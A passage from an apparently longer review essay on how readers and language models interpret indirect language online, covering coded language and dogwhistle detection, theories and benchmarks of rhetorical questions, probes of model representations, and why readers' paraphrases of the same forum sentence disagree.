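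The description helped GPT-5.4 much more with codes that follow a fixed rule, such as a simple cipher, than with existing words or signs that writers had given a new meaning. It raised the share of posts the model recognised from 59 to 95 percent for the first kind and from 56 to 71 percent for the second. A reader who knows a cipher's rule can decode a word that nobody has written before, but no rule reveals a familiar word's second meaning, so people must learn it from others or from seeing the word in use. Firoozfar and colleagues caution that they measured these differences using their own classes, which may favour their description.

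They also tried the description on 800 of the coded and ordinary Chinese reviews that Wan and colleagues collected. The share of correct answers rose from 58 to 70 percent for GPT-5.4, from 72 to 81 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 55 to 63 for DeepSeek V4. About half the reviews were coded, so without the description GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 had done little better than guessing. The description was in English and nobody had adapted it to Chinese, so the improvement suggests that knowledge of general methods can partly make up for not knowing a particular code.

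### Finding codes in innocent text

Readers who search hard for hidden meanings will find some the writer didn't intend. When de Kock and colleagues gave models example posts to help them find in-group words, most models found more of them but also mislabelled more ordinary words as in-group words. The description of coding methods led GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 to make more errors of a similar kind.

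False alarms matter more when coded language is rare. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews in Chinese and found coded language in only 19 of them, or 0.35 percent. They then searched for more coded reviews, which brought their full collection to 900 out of 7,744, or 12 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best overall score on this collection of the five models tested. It found 79 percent of the coded reviews, and 77 percent of the reviews it flagged were coded.

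DeepSeek-V3.2's 77 percent precision on a collection rich in codes is a poor guide to its precision on ordinary reviews. If the test used the whole collection, the model found 711 of the 900 coded reviews and wrongly flagged about 212 of the 6,844 others, a false-alarm rate of 3.1 percent. Among 100,000 ordinary restaurant reviews, about 350 would be coded. By a rough calculation, the model would find 277 of them and wrongly flag about 3,100 others, so only about 8 percent of the flagged reviews would be coded. The true figure might be higher, since some of the uncoded reviews in the collection were included because they looked suspicious.

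Some mistakes affect particular groups more than others. Wan and colleagues first suspected that an expression in one review was code, but it turned out to be Beijing dialect. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that some dogwhistles began as ordinary words in the language of the people they now target. A detector that flags every use of such a word would penalise members of the group for using their own vocabulary. Most expressions in Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary also have innocent meanings, which may be more common than the hidden ones.

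Disguised meaning is not always hostile. Firoozfar and colleagues note that people on social media use coded language to discuss sensitive subjects and to protect themselves, and recommend using software only to flag posts for further review. The reviewer would have to find out who wrote the post, for whom and in reply to what, which is seldom clear from a single sentence.

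## Rhetorical questions: how a question is read as a statement

A rhetorical question can have exactly the same words as a question that asks for information. Caponigro and Sprouse (2007), in *Rhetorical Questions as Questions*, imagine a committee hiring a specialist in semantics, the study of meaning. One applicant, Onavi, has never taken a class in it. A member who wants him off the shortlist asks, "What does he know about semantics?", and the others understand that he knows nothing about it. If the job were in syntax and the committee hoped for someone who also knew a little semantics, the same words would be an informational question, and somebody would have to check his application to answer it.

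In speech, intonation can help listeners recognize a rhetorical question. Caponigro and Sprouse cite research on English in which rhetorical questions with words like "who" or "what" ended on a falling pitch and informational ones on a rising pitch. Readers have only the text, which sometimes contains other clues. The linguist Jerrold Sadock noticed in 1971 that a question must be rhetorical when it begins with "after all" or when a clause with "yet" follows it. A question that comes after "I'm really curious" is informational. Most questions come without such clues, so linguists have tried to explain what else makes people take a question as a statement.

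### An assertion of the opposite

Sadock proposed that rhetorical questions have the form of questions but the meaning of negative statements. Han (2002), in *Interpreting interrogatives as rhetorical questions*, holds that they generally assert the opposite of what they seem to ask. "Did I tell you that writing a dissertation was easy?" asserts that the speaker did not say this, while "Didn't I tell you that writing a dissertation was easy?" asserts that the speaker did. In questions with "who" or "what", the question word is read as "nobody" or "nothing", so the committee member's question about Onavi means "He knows nothing about semantics."

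This account explains why "Who lifted a finger to help Luca?" can only be rhetorical. When "lift a finger" means "make the least effort", it normally needs a negative word. People say "Nobody lifted a finger" but not "Mina lifted a finger". If "who" means "nobody" in a rhetorical question, the expression has the negative word it needs.

The account fails when the answer is positive. Caponigro and Sprouse give the example of someone who says that you should always help your mother, and adds, "After all, who gave birth to you?" The answer is "my mom", and "nobody" would be absurd. Kiss and Lo (2021) point out that Han's analysis does not cover such questions. Yes-or-no questions can also have positive answers. Rohde (2006), in *Information Theoretic Approach to Rhetorical Questions*, mentions a speaker who asks whether schools have lowered their standards so far that anyone above average now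 counts as gifted, and who plainly thinks they have.

Another objection is that people can answer a rhetorical question but not a statement. Suppose two friends both know that Luca was the last person dancing at a party. One of them says, "You should stop saying that Luca didn't like the party. After all, who was the only one still dancing at 3am?" Either friend can then say "Luca". If the speaker had simply stated that Luca was the only one still dancing, "Luca" would make no sense as a reply.

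Even so, the opposite is often the right interpretation. Caponigro and Sprouse observe that "After all, who likes ice cream?" is hard to answer with "everybody", although nearly everyone likes it. "After all, who doesn't like ice cream?" is easy to answer with "nobody". They don't explain this preference for negative answers, but it makes the opposite a reasonable first guess for a reader, though the context can show that the guess is wrong.

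### An answer both sides know

Caponigro and Sprouse argue that a rhetorical question means the same as an informational one and differs only in who knows the answer. They treat the meaning of a question as the set of its possible complete answers. If Andrea and Luca are the only people being discussed, "Who walks?" has four possible answers: both of them, only Andrea, only Luca, or nobody. The question is informational if the speaker doesn't know which answer is true, and rhetorical if the true answer is already common ground.

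This account explains why nobody has to answer a rhetorical question and why the speaker may still answer it. It also allows positive answers, because any answer can be common ground. It predicts four kinds of question, depending on what each person knows.

| Who knows the answer | Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perhaps the addressee, but not the speaker | Informational | What time does the library close? |
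| The speaker, who is unsure whether the addressee does | Quiz or exam | What is the capital of Peru? |
| Both, and each knows that the other does | Rhetorical | Who gave birth to you? |
| Neither | Without a known answer | What's the meaning of life? |

In a pilot study, Caponigro and Sprouse asked 24 students to rate questions such as "Who danced with who first?" after short stories that made them either rhetorical or informational. The students found the two kinds about equally acceptable, as expected if both have the same grammar. However, each student rated only one question of each kind, which is too few to rule out a modest difference.

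Rohde also thinks the answer must be shared, but adds a way to measure how obvious it is. The measure is entropy, which expresses a person's uncertainty as a number of bits:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each possible answer. If John, Mary and Bob are the only people in question, "Who has spare time?" has eight possible answers, from nobody to all three. When all eight are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. In one of Rohde's examples, "nobody" has a probability of one half and the others share the rest unequally, which brings the entropy down to 2 bits. If "nobody" had a probability of 93 percent and each other answer 1 percent, it would be about 0.56 bits.

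Rohde counts an answer as obvious if the entropy of the possible answers is a small enough fraction of what it would be if they were all equally likely. Rohde does not specify how small the fraction must be. In the last example it is 0.19, but it would be 0.67 if "nobody" were only as likely as all the other answers together.

Low entropy shows that a person is confident in an answer, but not which answer. If "John" rather than "nobody" had the probability of one half, the entropy would still be 2 bits. Rohde therefore also requires the speaker and the addressee to have sufficiently similar answers in mind, though not necessarily identical ones. When a parent asks how high taxes will be by the time the children grow up, two people can agree on "very high" while imagining different rates.

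### When writer and reader do not share the answer

In Monty Python's film *Life of Brian*, a rebel leader asks, "What have the Romans ever done for us?" He expects the answer "nothing", but a follower mentions the aqueduct. Rohde uses the line as an example of rhetorical failure, in which the speaker and addressee each find a different answer obvious. A rhetorical question can also fail because the addressee finds no answer obvious. For example, someone might call the question about taxes a tough one, since taxes could go up or down.

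On Han's account, the rebel leader asserts something false and his follower corrects him. This is close to how the film's audience understands the scene, because viewers can tell what he means and know he is wrong. On Caponigro and Sprouse's account, his question isn't rhetorical, because "nothing" was never common ground. It would have to be a quiz question, but he isn't testing what his followers know.

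In *Rhetorical questions*, Biezma and Rawlins (2017) avoid this problem by arguing that a rhetorical question presupposes that the context already settles the answer. Addressees can accommodate a presupposition, as Bob did when he learned that Alice had a sister. Likewise, a reader with no opinion about the Romans could accept that they had done nothing and read on as if everyone had already agreed.

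| Account | If the reader has no opinion | If the reader believes the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion of the opposite (Han) | The reader learns what the writer thinks and may believe it | The reader disagrees with the writer's claim |
| Obvious answer (Rohde) | The question fails because no answer is obvious to the reader | The question fails because the obvious answers differ |
| Answer in common ground (Caponigro and Sprouse) | The question is not rhetorical, and is closest to a quiz question | The question is not rhetorical, and no other category fits well |
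| Presupposed answer (Biezma and Rawlins) | The reader can accept the answer as if it were already shared | The reader can object that the answer is not shared |

These differences matter most in arguments, where the writer usually wants to convince people who don't yet agree. According to *Meaning and use of rhetorical questions* (2007), rhetorical questions persuade because they present a statement as following from the common ground rather than as the writer's opinion. *Manoeuvring Strategically With Rhetorical Questions* (2006) describes a rhetorical question as a proposal to accept a common starting point. Anyone who rejects the proposal has to object to both the claim and the suggestion that everybody accepts it.

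An account that requires the writer and reader to share the answer beforehand is therefore too strict for many rhetorical questions on forums. The writer only has to treat the answer as shared. A reader who recognises this can work out the writer's point without agreeing with it.

Sometimes a writer can't pretend that the reader already accepts the answer. If one person says a tax is illegal and another replies, "Since when is it illegal?", the reply contradicts the first person. Kiss argues in *On the role of the Speaker’s beliefs in some biased questions* that such questions are denials rather than rhetorical questions, because of what the speaker thinks the addressee believes. In a dataset with only two labels, rhetorical and informational, they would probably be labelled rhetorical anyway, since they don't ask for an answer.

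### The question about Lenin

In the question "Do people even know why Lenin abandoned Socialism?", the strongest clue to a rhetorical reading is "even", though nothing in the sentence forces that reading. "Even" suggests that knowing the reason is the least one could expect of people, and that they probably don't know it. Without that word, the sentence could easily be read as a genuine question about whether the reason is common knowledge.

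Some expressions similarly push a question towards a negative answer. Jeong (2019), in *Preposed negation questions with strong NPIs*, compares "Didn't Mr. Tansley bring something?", whose speaker thinks he probably did, with "Did Mr. Tansley bring ANYTHING?", whose speaker leans towards thinking he didn't. "Even" often has this effect in online arguments, as in "Do you even read what anyone posts?", a sarcastic example from a debate forum. But a question with "even" can also be sincere, as it may be when a travel companion asks "Do you even have a passport?"

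The reader also needs some idea of what people know about Lenin. If a reader thinks it 95 percent likely that most people don't know the reason, the entropy of the two possible answers is about 0.29 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit, so the answer is fairly obvious. At 70 percent, the entropy is 0.88 bits, which is close to the maximum. A reader who is that unsure might still recognise from the word "even" that the question is rhetorical, and then take the answer from the writer.

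By Han's rule, the question asserts that people don't know why Lenin abandoned socialism. The reader in Allein and colleagues' study wrote the weaker "Many people don't know why Lenin abandoned Socialism." This is sensible, because the writer presumably claims to know the reason and so can't mean that nobody does. The rewording leaves out the writer's implied claim to know the reason and any criticism of the people concerned, who might be the general public or only those who praise Lenin in arguments.

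The rewording keeps the presupposition that Lenin abandoned socialism, as any direct answer would. A reader who wants to dispute it has to challenge the question instead of answering it, for example by saying "He never did."

Historians and political writers could well dispute it. The writer may have had in mind the New Economic Policy of 1921, which allowed some private trade after the strict state control of the civil war. *Lenin's Final Writings Are More Talked About Than Read* (2024), an article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, reports broad agreement that Lenin's last articles developed his thinking about this policy, but little agreement about where he was heading. Someone can know the policy well and still regard it as a detour on the way to socialism.

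The writer therefore treats two claims as shared with the reader: that Lenin abandoned socialism, and that many people don't know why. The theories of rhetorical questions are mainly about the answer, so they cover only the second claim. The question could be reworded as "The writer believes that Lenin abandoned socialism and that many people don't know why," which leaves open whether Lenin did abandon socialism.

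The rest of the post might also change the interpretation. If the writer went on to explain Lenin's reasons, the question was partly an introduction to that explanation. If the writer next asked for a survey of public knowledge, the question was informational after all.

### What people use rhetorical questions for

People use rhetorical questions for more than making claims. In 1994, the psychologists Richard Roberts and Roger Kreuz asked people what purposes such questions serve, and each person could name several. *Are you serious?* (Oraby, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) reports that 72 percent of participants mentioned clarifying something, 56 percent expressing a negative emotion and 39 percent managing the conversation. Emphasis and positive emotion each came up in 28 percent of cases. A reader who interprets a rhetorical question only as a claim may miss that the writer is annoyed.

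Rhetorical questions also served many of the same purposes as irony and sarcasm. Oraby and colleagues showed crowdworkers 4,840 rhetorical questions from debate forums, together with the words that followed them. In about a quarter of the questions, at least three of five workers found sarcasm.

Sarcastic questions are difficult for every account based on the literal answer. One forum writer asks an opponent "Can you read?" and then complains that the opponent never listens to others. Both of them know that the answer is yes, since the opponent has been writing replies. If the question only drew attention to that answer, it would be a strange compliment, and if it asserted the opposite, it would mean that the opponent is illiterate. The writer means that the opponent has paid no attention to what others wrote, which the reader has to infer from the earlier posts and from the fact that "You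 can't read" is obviously false.

### Recognising ambiguous questions

Early programs learned to recognise rhetorical questions from examples that made the task much easier. As a rule of thumb, Oraby and colleagues counted a question as rhetorical if it came in the middle of a post and the writer immediately answered it. They then trained a program to tell these from questions in factual posts, and it reached an F1 of 0.76 on the rhetorical ones. Since the two sets came from different kinds of post, the program may partly have learned to tell heated arguments from factual discussion. Other researchers took their examples from telephone calls, a British talk show and tweets.

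Few questions in the older collections were ambiguous enough to need much context. In *Studying Rhetorically Ambiguous Questions*, Ikumariegbe, Blanco and Riloff (2025) counted only 161 of 9,411 questions from telephone calls and 16 of 2,867 from the talk show. Their example is "Why not?", which can be a way to accept an invitation to coffee, but is a request for a reason when someone has just said not to take the usual route. They also cite an estimate by the linguist Džemal Špago that only about 15 percent of rhetorical questions are easy to tell from informational ones.

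To build a harder test, the researchers searched more than 24 million Reddit posts for the most frequent questions and labelled 50 examples of each of the top 20. Some were nearly always of one kind. "Seriously?" was rhetorical in 90 percent of the examples, "Source?" in 6 percent and "What should I do?" in none, but "Why?" was rhetorical in 52 percent. The researchers then collected 200 questions ending in each of "why", "what", "why not", "so" and "how". After they removed cases in which the writer was not really asking anything, such as quotations, 971 questions remained. Of these, 488, or about half, were rhetorical in some contexts and informational in others.

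Two graduate students, one in computer science and one in linguistics, labelled the questions in context. Their agreement on the 500 questions they both labelled was 0.66 (kappa), and they settled disagreements by discussion. In one case, somebody had recommended free-range farming while admitting that there was too little grazing land to meet demand. The reply was "If there isn't enough grazeland... then... free range... how?" This could be a request for a practical explanation, but the annotators decided that the writer was expressing disbelief.

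A question's position is a useful clue to whether it is informational or rhetorical. Among questions ending in "why" in the test set, 57 percent of the informational ones came at the end of the comment, compared with 9 percent of the rhetorical ones. People who want an answer often stop and wait for it. By Bayes' rule, if such a question ends the comment, the probability that it is informational rises from 41 to about 81 percent. The clue is far from perfect, because many people ask for information and then keep writing.

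Ikumariegbe and colleagues tested models on the 484 questions that remained from those both students had labelled. About two thirds of these 484 were rhetorical. The researchers gave the models the paragraph containing each question. The table shows some of the results. "Fine-tuned" means they trained the model further on 384 other questions from the collection.

| Model | Macro F1 | Rhetorical questions recognised (%) | Informational questions recognised (%) |
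|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "rhetorical" | 0.40 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.56 | 93 | 22 |
| o4-mini | 0.60 | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.65 | 55 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 76 | 72 |
| o3 | 0.74 | 73 | 78 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 0.79 | 77 | 86 |

A program that always answers "rhetorical" would score 0.79 on the rhetorical questions alone, the same as OpenAI's o3, so macro F1 is the fairer measure. Although o3 works through a problem step by step before answering, it did hardly better than GPT-4o, which does not. The smaller reasoning model o4-mini did much worse than either.

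The researchers found that models more often classified rhetorical questions as informational than the reverse. The fine-tuned GPT-4o labeled 72 rhetorical questions informational and 23 informational questions rhetorical. But the test contained about twice as many rhetorical questions, so these counts exaggerate the difference. The model misclassified about 23 percent of the rhetorical questions and 14 percent of the informational ones. Llama instead labeled most informational questions rhetorical.

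Many of the rhetorical questions missed by the fine-tuned model expressed a challenge, disbelief or sarcasm. Some had obvious signs, such as the row of question marks in "How?????" The model also misclassified some requests for clarification as rhetorical questions. Its macro F1 was highest for questions ending in "so" (0.84) and lowest for those ending in "why not" (0.70).

Context helped up to a point. Without further training, GPT-4o did better when it was given the whole paragraph than when it was given only the question, and better still with more of the discussion. Its score fell slightly when it was given both the full comment and the one before it. Models also used a label too often when the instructions mentioned only that one of the two, much as GPT-3 found more dogwhistles when the prompt hinted at a secret meaning.

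Ikumariegbe and colleagues report no human score on the same scale, but a rough comparison is possible. If each annotator called about two thirds of the questions rhetorical, a kappa of 0.66 means they agreed on about 85 percent. The fine-tuned GPT-4o agreed with the final labels on 80 percent, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.59.

That comparison makes the model look too good relative to the annotators. When two annotators disagree and then settle on one of their two labels, one of them had already chosen the final label. On average, each annotator would therefore have matched about 92 percent of the final labels. That figure is biased in the annotators' favor, because they decided what counted as correct. A fair comparison would need new readers who see the same paragraph as the model.

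OpenAI and Meta released the tested models in 2024 and 2025. Short, ambiguous questions were harder for these models than the older tests suggested, but later models may do much better.

### Looking inside the models

A model that correctly labels questions as rhetorical or not might have learned what rhetorical questions have in common, or might rely on several separate clues. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of either in the numbers that models compute as they read.

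A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total is usually higher for rhetorical questions than for informational ones, the numbers contain information that separates the two.

One way to find the weights is to subtract the average list for informational questions from the average list for rhetorical questions. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for rhetorical questions and (1, 2) for informational ones. The weights would be (2, −1). A new question with the list (2.5, 1) would score 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4, while one with (1, 3) would score −1, so the probe would rank the first as more rhetorical. Yao and colleagues also used two standard methods that learn the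 weights by trying to separate the labelled examples.

They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen rhetorical question scores higher than a randomly chosen informational one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two rhetorical questions score 4 and 2, and two informational ones score 3 and 1, the rhetorical question scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

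The main experiments used two openly available models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and two sets of questions, the Reddit collection and 4,997 questions from Twitter. Probes trained and tested on the same collection reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on the tweets and 0.8 to 0.85 on the Reddit questions. Probes trained on one collection and tested on the other still reached around 0.7 to 0.8, so something in the models' internal numbers distinguishes rhetorical questions in both collections.

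If both probes had found the same internal feature, they should also agree about which questions are the most rhetorical. Yao and colleagues ranked the questions in one collection twice, once with a probe trained on that collection and once with a probe trained on the other, and compared the top fifth of each ranking. The overlap (the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was often below 0.2. At 0.2, the lists would share a third of their questions. Two random lists of that length would share about a fifth, so the probes agreed only a little more than chance. They agreed more about the least rhetorical questions, with an overlap of 0.3 to 0.4.

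The highest-ranked Reddit examples suggest why the probes disagreed. The probe trained on Reddit ranked long arguments highly when a question introduced the next step. In its top example, the writer quotes someone who admires human architecture, asks "So?" and points out that spiders spin incredible webs. The probe trained on Twitter ranked short, punchy questions highly. Its top example was a passage of legal advice that ended with a joke; the Reddit-trained probe ranked that passage only 230th. The Twitter-trained probe's second-ranked example was a request for clarification that the annotators had labelled informational.

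Yao and colleagues conclude that models represent rhetorical questions through several cues rather than one shared feature. This is plausible, but some of the disagreement between probes could have other causes. A probe trained on a few hundred examples picks up accidental patterns as well as real ones, so two probes for the same feature could also produce different top lists. The collections also differed in length, topic and annotators. Comparing probes trained on separate halves of one collection would show how much disagreement arises by chance.

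The researchers also tested whether the numbers they had found affect what a model writes. They added the weights from the averaging method to Qwen3-32B's internal numbers while it wrote follow-up questions for 400 tweets. GPT-5.1 then rated how rhetorical the questions were from 1 to 10. Stronger interventions produced higher ratings, which reached about 7 at several layers. The intervention clearly changed the model's questions, but GPT-5.1's instructions defined a rhetorical question partly by its "highly persuasive tone". More forceful questions could therefore have received higher ratings even if their answers were no more obvious.

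### From the label to the statement

A model can correctly label a question as rhetorical without identifying what the writer means. Reversing the question, the obvious shortcut, gives the intended meaning only some of the time.

| Question and situation | Simple reversal | What the writer probably means |
|---|---|---|
| "What does he know about semantics?", about an unqualified applicant | He knows nothing about semantics | The same |
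| "Who gave birth to you?", to someone reluctant to help their mother | Nobody gave birth to you | Your mother did, so you should help her |
| "Can you read?", to an opponent in a debate | You can't read | You ignored what other people wrote |
| "Why not?", in reply to an invitation | There is no reason not to | Yes, I'd like to come |
| "So?", in reply to praise of human architecture | None | Fine buildings don't make humans superior |

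A model would get full marks on the tests of Reddit questions for labelling all five cases "rhetorical". The tests help in deciding whether a chatbot should answer a question, but they don't measure whether it understands the writer's point. The probes don't measure this either, because researchers train them with the same two labels.

Research on rhetorical language has generally focused on detecting it. *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (Kühn, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2024) reviews methods for detecting 24 figures of speech and deliberately leaves out their interpretation, citing a lack of research. Allein and colleagues' readers did write interpretations, so their collection could supply material for a test. Someone would first have to pick out the rhetorical questions, and each one might have several acceptable interpretations.

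Such a test would also need careful scoring. "Many people know why Lenin abandoned socialism" differs from the reader's rewording only by the word "don't", but reverses the point. "Few people understand Lenin's change of course" shares far fewer words with the rewording but is much closer in meaning. It also drops the claim that Lenin abandoned socialism, which could count as a mistake or as sensible caution. The result would be easier to interpret if a model were asked separately whether the writer thinks most people know the reason, and then whether the writer thinks Lenin abandoned socialism at all.

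## Why readers of the same sentence disagree

A writer on r/ChangeMyView said they had heard a lot about adults who change jobs just to get higher wages, and ended the sentence with "and honestly?" Five people paraphrased it. One wrote, "Adults are changing jobs for bigger paychecks," which stays close to the original. Another wrote, "People are only interested in money and not stability," and a third, "Capital pursuit is not worth moral sacrifice." The last two added an opinion, but the sentence ends before the writer gives one, and the next sentence could have condemned these people or said they were right.

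### Nearly ten thousand rewordings

The example comes from the collection Allein and colleagues built to study how interpretations differ. They began with 6,820 sentences from 396 posts, written between July 2020 and March 2022. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, marked the people each sentence mentioned and decided whether the writer implied anything about those people's character, such as greed or loyalty. Two workers judged each sentence, and a third decided when they disagreed. The researchers kept the 2,018 sentences in which a majority saw such a judgment.

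At least five workers then read each of these sentences along with the post's title. They rated their attitude to the writer on a five-point scale, rewrote the sentence, and described any trait they thought the writer implied and whether it was good or bad. They also classified the trait using Aristotle's scheme, in which a virtue is the mean between two vices, as courage is between cowardice and rashness. The researchers discarded rewordings that were badly written or unrelated to the sentence, which may also have removed some of the worst misunderstandings. That left 9,851 rewordings, just under five per sentence.

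All the readers found an implied judgment in only 291 sentences (14.42 percent), although the researchers had chosen every sentence because it seemed to contain one. Unanimity can be rare even when each reader finds a judgment in most sentences. If each of five readers independently had a 68 percent chance of finding one, all five would do so about 14.5 percent of the time. Unanimity is more common when some sentences are clearer than others, so the actual average chance was probably a little below 68 percent.

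Readers who did see a trait often disagreed about whether it was good or bad. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.354, so they disagreed about 65 percent as often as they would have by chance. For example, if 70 percent of all their labels were "bad", two readers choosing labels at random in that proportion would disagree 42 percent of the time, while two readers with an alpha of 0.354 would disagree 27 percent of the time.

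The rewordings also strayed from what the sentences said. Allein and colleagues used a program trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, and it classified about a third of the rewordings as not following from the original. This figure is not a count of mistakes, because a rewording that correctly brings out an implicature would also fail the test, and the program can be wrong.

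Two automatic measures compared the readers' rewordings with the originals. BLEU-1, which mainly counts shared words, averaged 10 out of 100, so readers had clearly followed the instruction not to copy. BERTScore, which compares a language model's numerical representations of the words and can therefore match synonyms, averaged 0.96 out of 1. This is weak evidence that the rewordings kept the original meaning, because BERTScore was high for almost everything in this study. When the researchers had GPT-2 write interpretations, the output included a good deal of nonsense, such as "jobs are jumping", but still scored between 0.95 and 0.97 against what readers had written. Allein and colleagues warn that BERTScore misses subtle differences in meaning.

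Some of the variation probably has little to do with interpretation. One worker replaced "usually" with "conventionally" and "want" with the obscure "optate", but kept a grammatical slip from the original. This worker seems to have used a thesaurus or a paraphrasing program. The workers did the task between April and August 2022, before ChatGPT was available, but simpler paraphrasing tools already existed.

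### Knowledge, attitudes and beliefs

Readers can disagree because they know different things, as the weight-lifters and music students did when they read about Rocky. Forum readers surely differ in the same way, but this collection cannot show how much. The annotations do not record what each reader knew, and Allein and colleagues did not select workers by age, education or politics. They also suspect that most of the workers were American, so the collection may understate how differently people elsewhere would read the same posts.

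The evidence about common ground is even weaker. Allein and colleagues looked through the rewordings and noticed that some readers had expanded an abbreviation, recognised a public dispute or turned a rhetorical question into a statement. They did not count these cases, so we don't know whether they are typical. Readers may also have spelled out "BLM" only because they saw so little of the post.

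What readers believe about the writer can change what they take the words to mean. In 1948 the psychologist Solomon Asch reported an experiment with Thomas Jefferson's remark that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing". Students who thought Jefferson wrote it tended to take "rebellion" to mean political agitation, while those who thought Lenin wrote it took the word to mean revolution. Asch concluded that the two groups were not really judging the same statement. Both readings were sensible, because Lenin would probably have meant something different by those words.

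Forum writers are rarely famous, so readers form an impression of them from the text. In the collection, 44 percent of readers' ratings of the writer were neutral, and the rest were split almost equally between positive and negative. Pairs of readers who differed more in their attitudes toward the writer and the traits they saw in the writer also tended to reword the sentence more differently, with a correlation of 0.59. This does not show that attitudes shaped interpretations, because readers rated the writer after reading the sentence, and someone who takes a remark as contempt for women will probably dislike whoever wrote it. The measure also combined attitudes with judgments about the writer's character, which are part of an interpretation.

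Readers' beliefs about a subject also affect how they understand a text. The psychologists Tobias Richter and Johanna Maier studied people who read texts arguing for opposite sides of a scientific controversy, such as the causes of global warming. Readers tended to form a better situation model of the side they agreed with. Poor memory doesn't fully explain this, since they could remember the opposing text's statements equally well or better. In a 2017 article, Richter and Maier explained the pattern in two steps. First, readers routinely check what they read against their beliefs, a process Richter and Singer call validation, and put less effort into information that conflicts with those beliefs. Readers can then work through the conflict and reach a more balanced understanding, but only if they have the motivation and the necessary knowledge.

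Those readers had whole texts that stated their positions openly. Readers' own beliefs can have more influence on how they interpret a single sentence, because a reader who finds a claim absurd can decide that the writer is only reporting it. This could explain why the reader thought that the writer disagreed with the commenters who called women pickier than men, but it is a guess, since nobody asked what that reader believed.

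Readers also fill gaps with general expectations about people (social templates). One writer asked why a cisgender person (someone who is not transgender) would not want to date a trans person, "or why he broke up". A reader added "with her", although the sentence doesn't give the partner's gender. Another writer was not sure whether "the guy I'm seeing" knew something, and a reader referred to the writer as "her", although that sentence doesn't give the writer's gender.

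People seem to make such assumptions while they read, not only when asked to rewrite a sentence. In an experiment published in 1996, Manuel Carreiras, Alan Garnham and colleagues found that English speakers slowed down when a text mentioned someone in a stereotypically male job, such as an electrician, and then called that person "she", apparently because they had already pictured a man.

A template can be a good guess and still produce systematic errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent of a forum's writers are men, and that 5 percent of the men and 95 percent of the women would use the phrase "a guy I'm seeing". Men who used the phrase would make up 3.5 percent of the forum's writers, and women who used it 28.5 percent. A reader who assumed that the writer was a woman would be right 89 percent of the time, but would mistake every gay man who used the phrase for a woman. A reader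 who wrote "the writer's partner" would avoid this risk without losing any information from the sentence.

### The writer's share

Writers add to the disagreement when they leave out things that seem obvious to them. Kruger and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, had students send statements to a partner, some serious and some sarcastic. Senders who used e-mail expected their partners to recognise the tone about 78 percent of the time, but the partners did so 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Senders who spoke the statements aloud were about equally confident, but their partners recognised the tone 73 percent of the time.

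Kruger and colleagues think that people "hear" the intended tone as they write and forget that the reader can't. In a later experiment, senders became less overconfident after reading their messages aloud in the wrong tone, so that a sarcastic remark sounded serious. The messages were isolated statements on set topics, so the 56 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary correspondence, where earlier messages often make the tone clear.

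Knowing the other person does not necessarily prevent misunderstanding. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010), in *The closeness-communication bias*, argue that people overestimate how well they communicate, and do so more with friends than with strangers, because they stop checking whether a friend shares their point of view. Kruger and colleagues had found no such difference over e-mail.

Speakers can overestimate their clarity too. Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly gave people ambiguous sentences, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", and asked them to convey one of the two meanings aloud. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Illusion of Transparency*, speakers thought listeners had understood 72 percent of the time, but listeners had understood only 61 percent of the time. Speakers also seem to have missed 46 percent of the misunderstandings. The University of Chicago Chronicle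 reported that figure as how often speakers were wrong when they thought they had been understood, which does not fit the totals. On the first reading, speakers missed 46 percent of the 39 percent of sentences that were misunderstood, or 18 percent of all sentences. They were therefore wrong in a quarter of the cases where they thought they had been understood.

Readers can make a similar mistake when they judge how someone else will interpret a message. *Language users as problem solvers* (Keysar, 1998) describes a story in which Mark takes his parents to a restaurant June recommended and later tells her that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". Some readers learned that the dinner had been bad and others that it had been good, but June didn't know which. Yudkowsky reports that 59 percent of the readers who knew the dinner was bad thought June would notice sarcasm, compared with 3 percent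 of those who knew it was good. The effect was the same when Mark left a written note, so readers weren't just imagining a sarcastic tone of voice.

On Keysar's account, readers first use everything they know to work out what Mark means, and his meaning then seems obvious from the words. They correct for June's point of view afterwards, often not by enough. When they had to answer quickly, they credited her with even more of their own understanding. Keysar doubts that readers simply lost track of what June knew, because in another version, where the dinner was bad but Mark wanted to spare her feelings, they expected her to take the compliment as sincere even though they still knew the truth about the food.

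*Illusory transparency revisited* (Gerrig, Ohaeri and Brennan, 2000) repeated the experiment and found the same difference, but its next experiment cast doubt on the explanation. It added stories that gave readers no private information. Readers of these stories were just as likely to judge the remarks sarcastic as readers who knew that things had gone badly. Readers therefore didn't need to know about a bad dinner to give that answer, perhaps because "marvelous, just marvelous" sounds sarcastic anyway.

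This does not explain everything, because the information that the dinner was good was also private, and it should have made no difference either if readers had judged only by what June knew. Gerrig and colleagues think readers assumed that characters are cooperative and rational, and so would not say something their listeners were bound to misunderstand. When a story gave a character a reason to conceal what they meant, readers used the private information appropriately. Keysar replied to these objections, and the critics answered in *What can we conclude from speakers behaving badly?* that participants had probably responded to cues about what the experimenters wanted.

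The effect is better supported than any one explanation of it. Klin and Weingartner (2009), in *Who Knows What?*, found it in three further experiments, including cases where a character read a message written for somebody else. Most people who come across a forum post are in a similar position.

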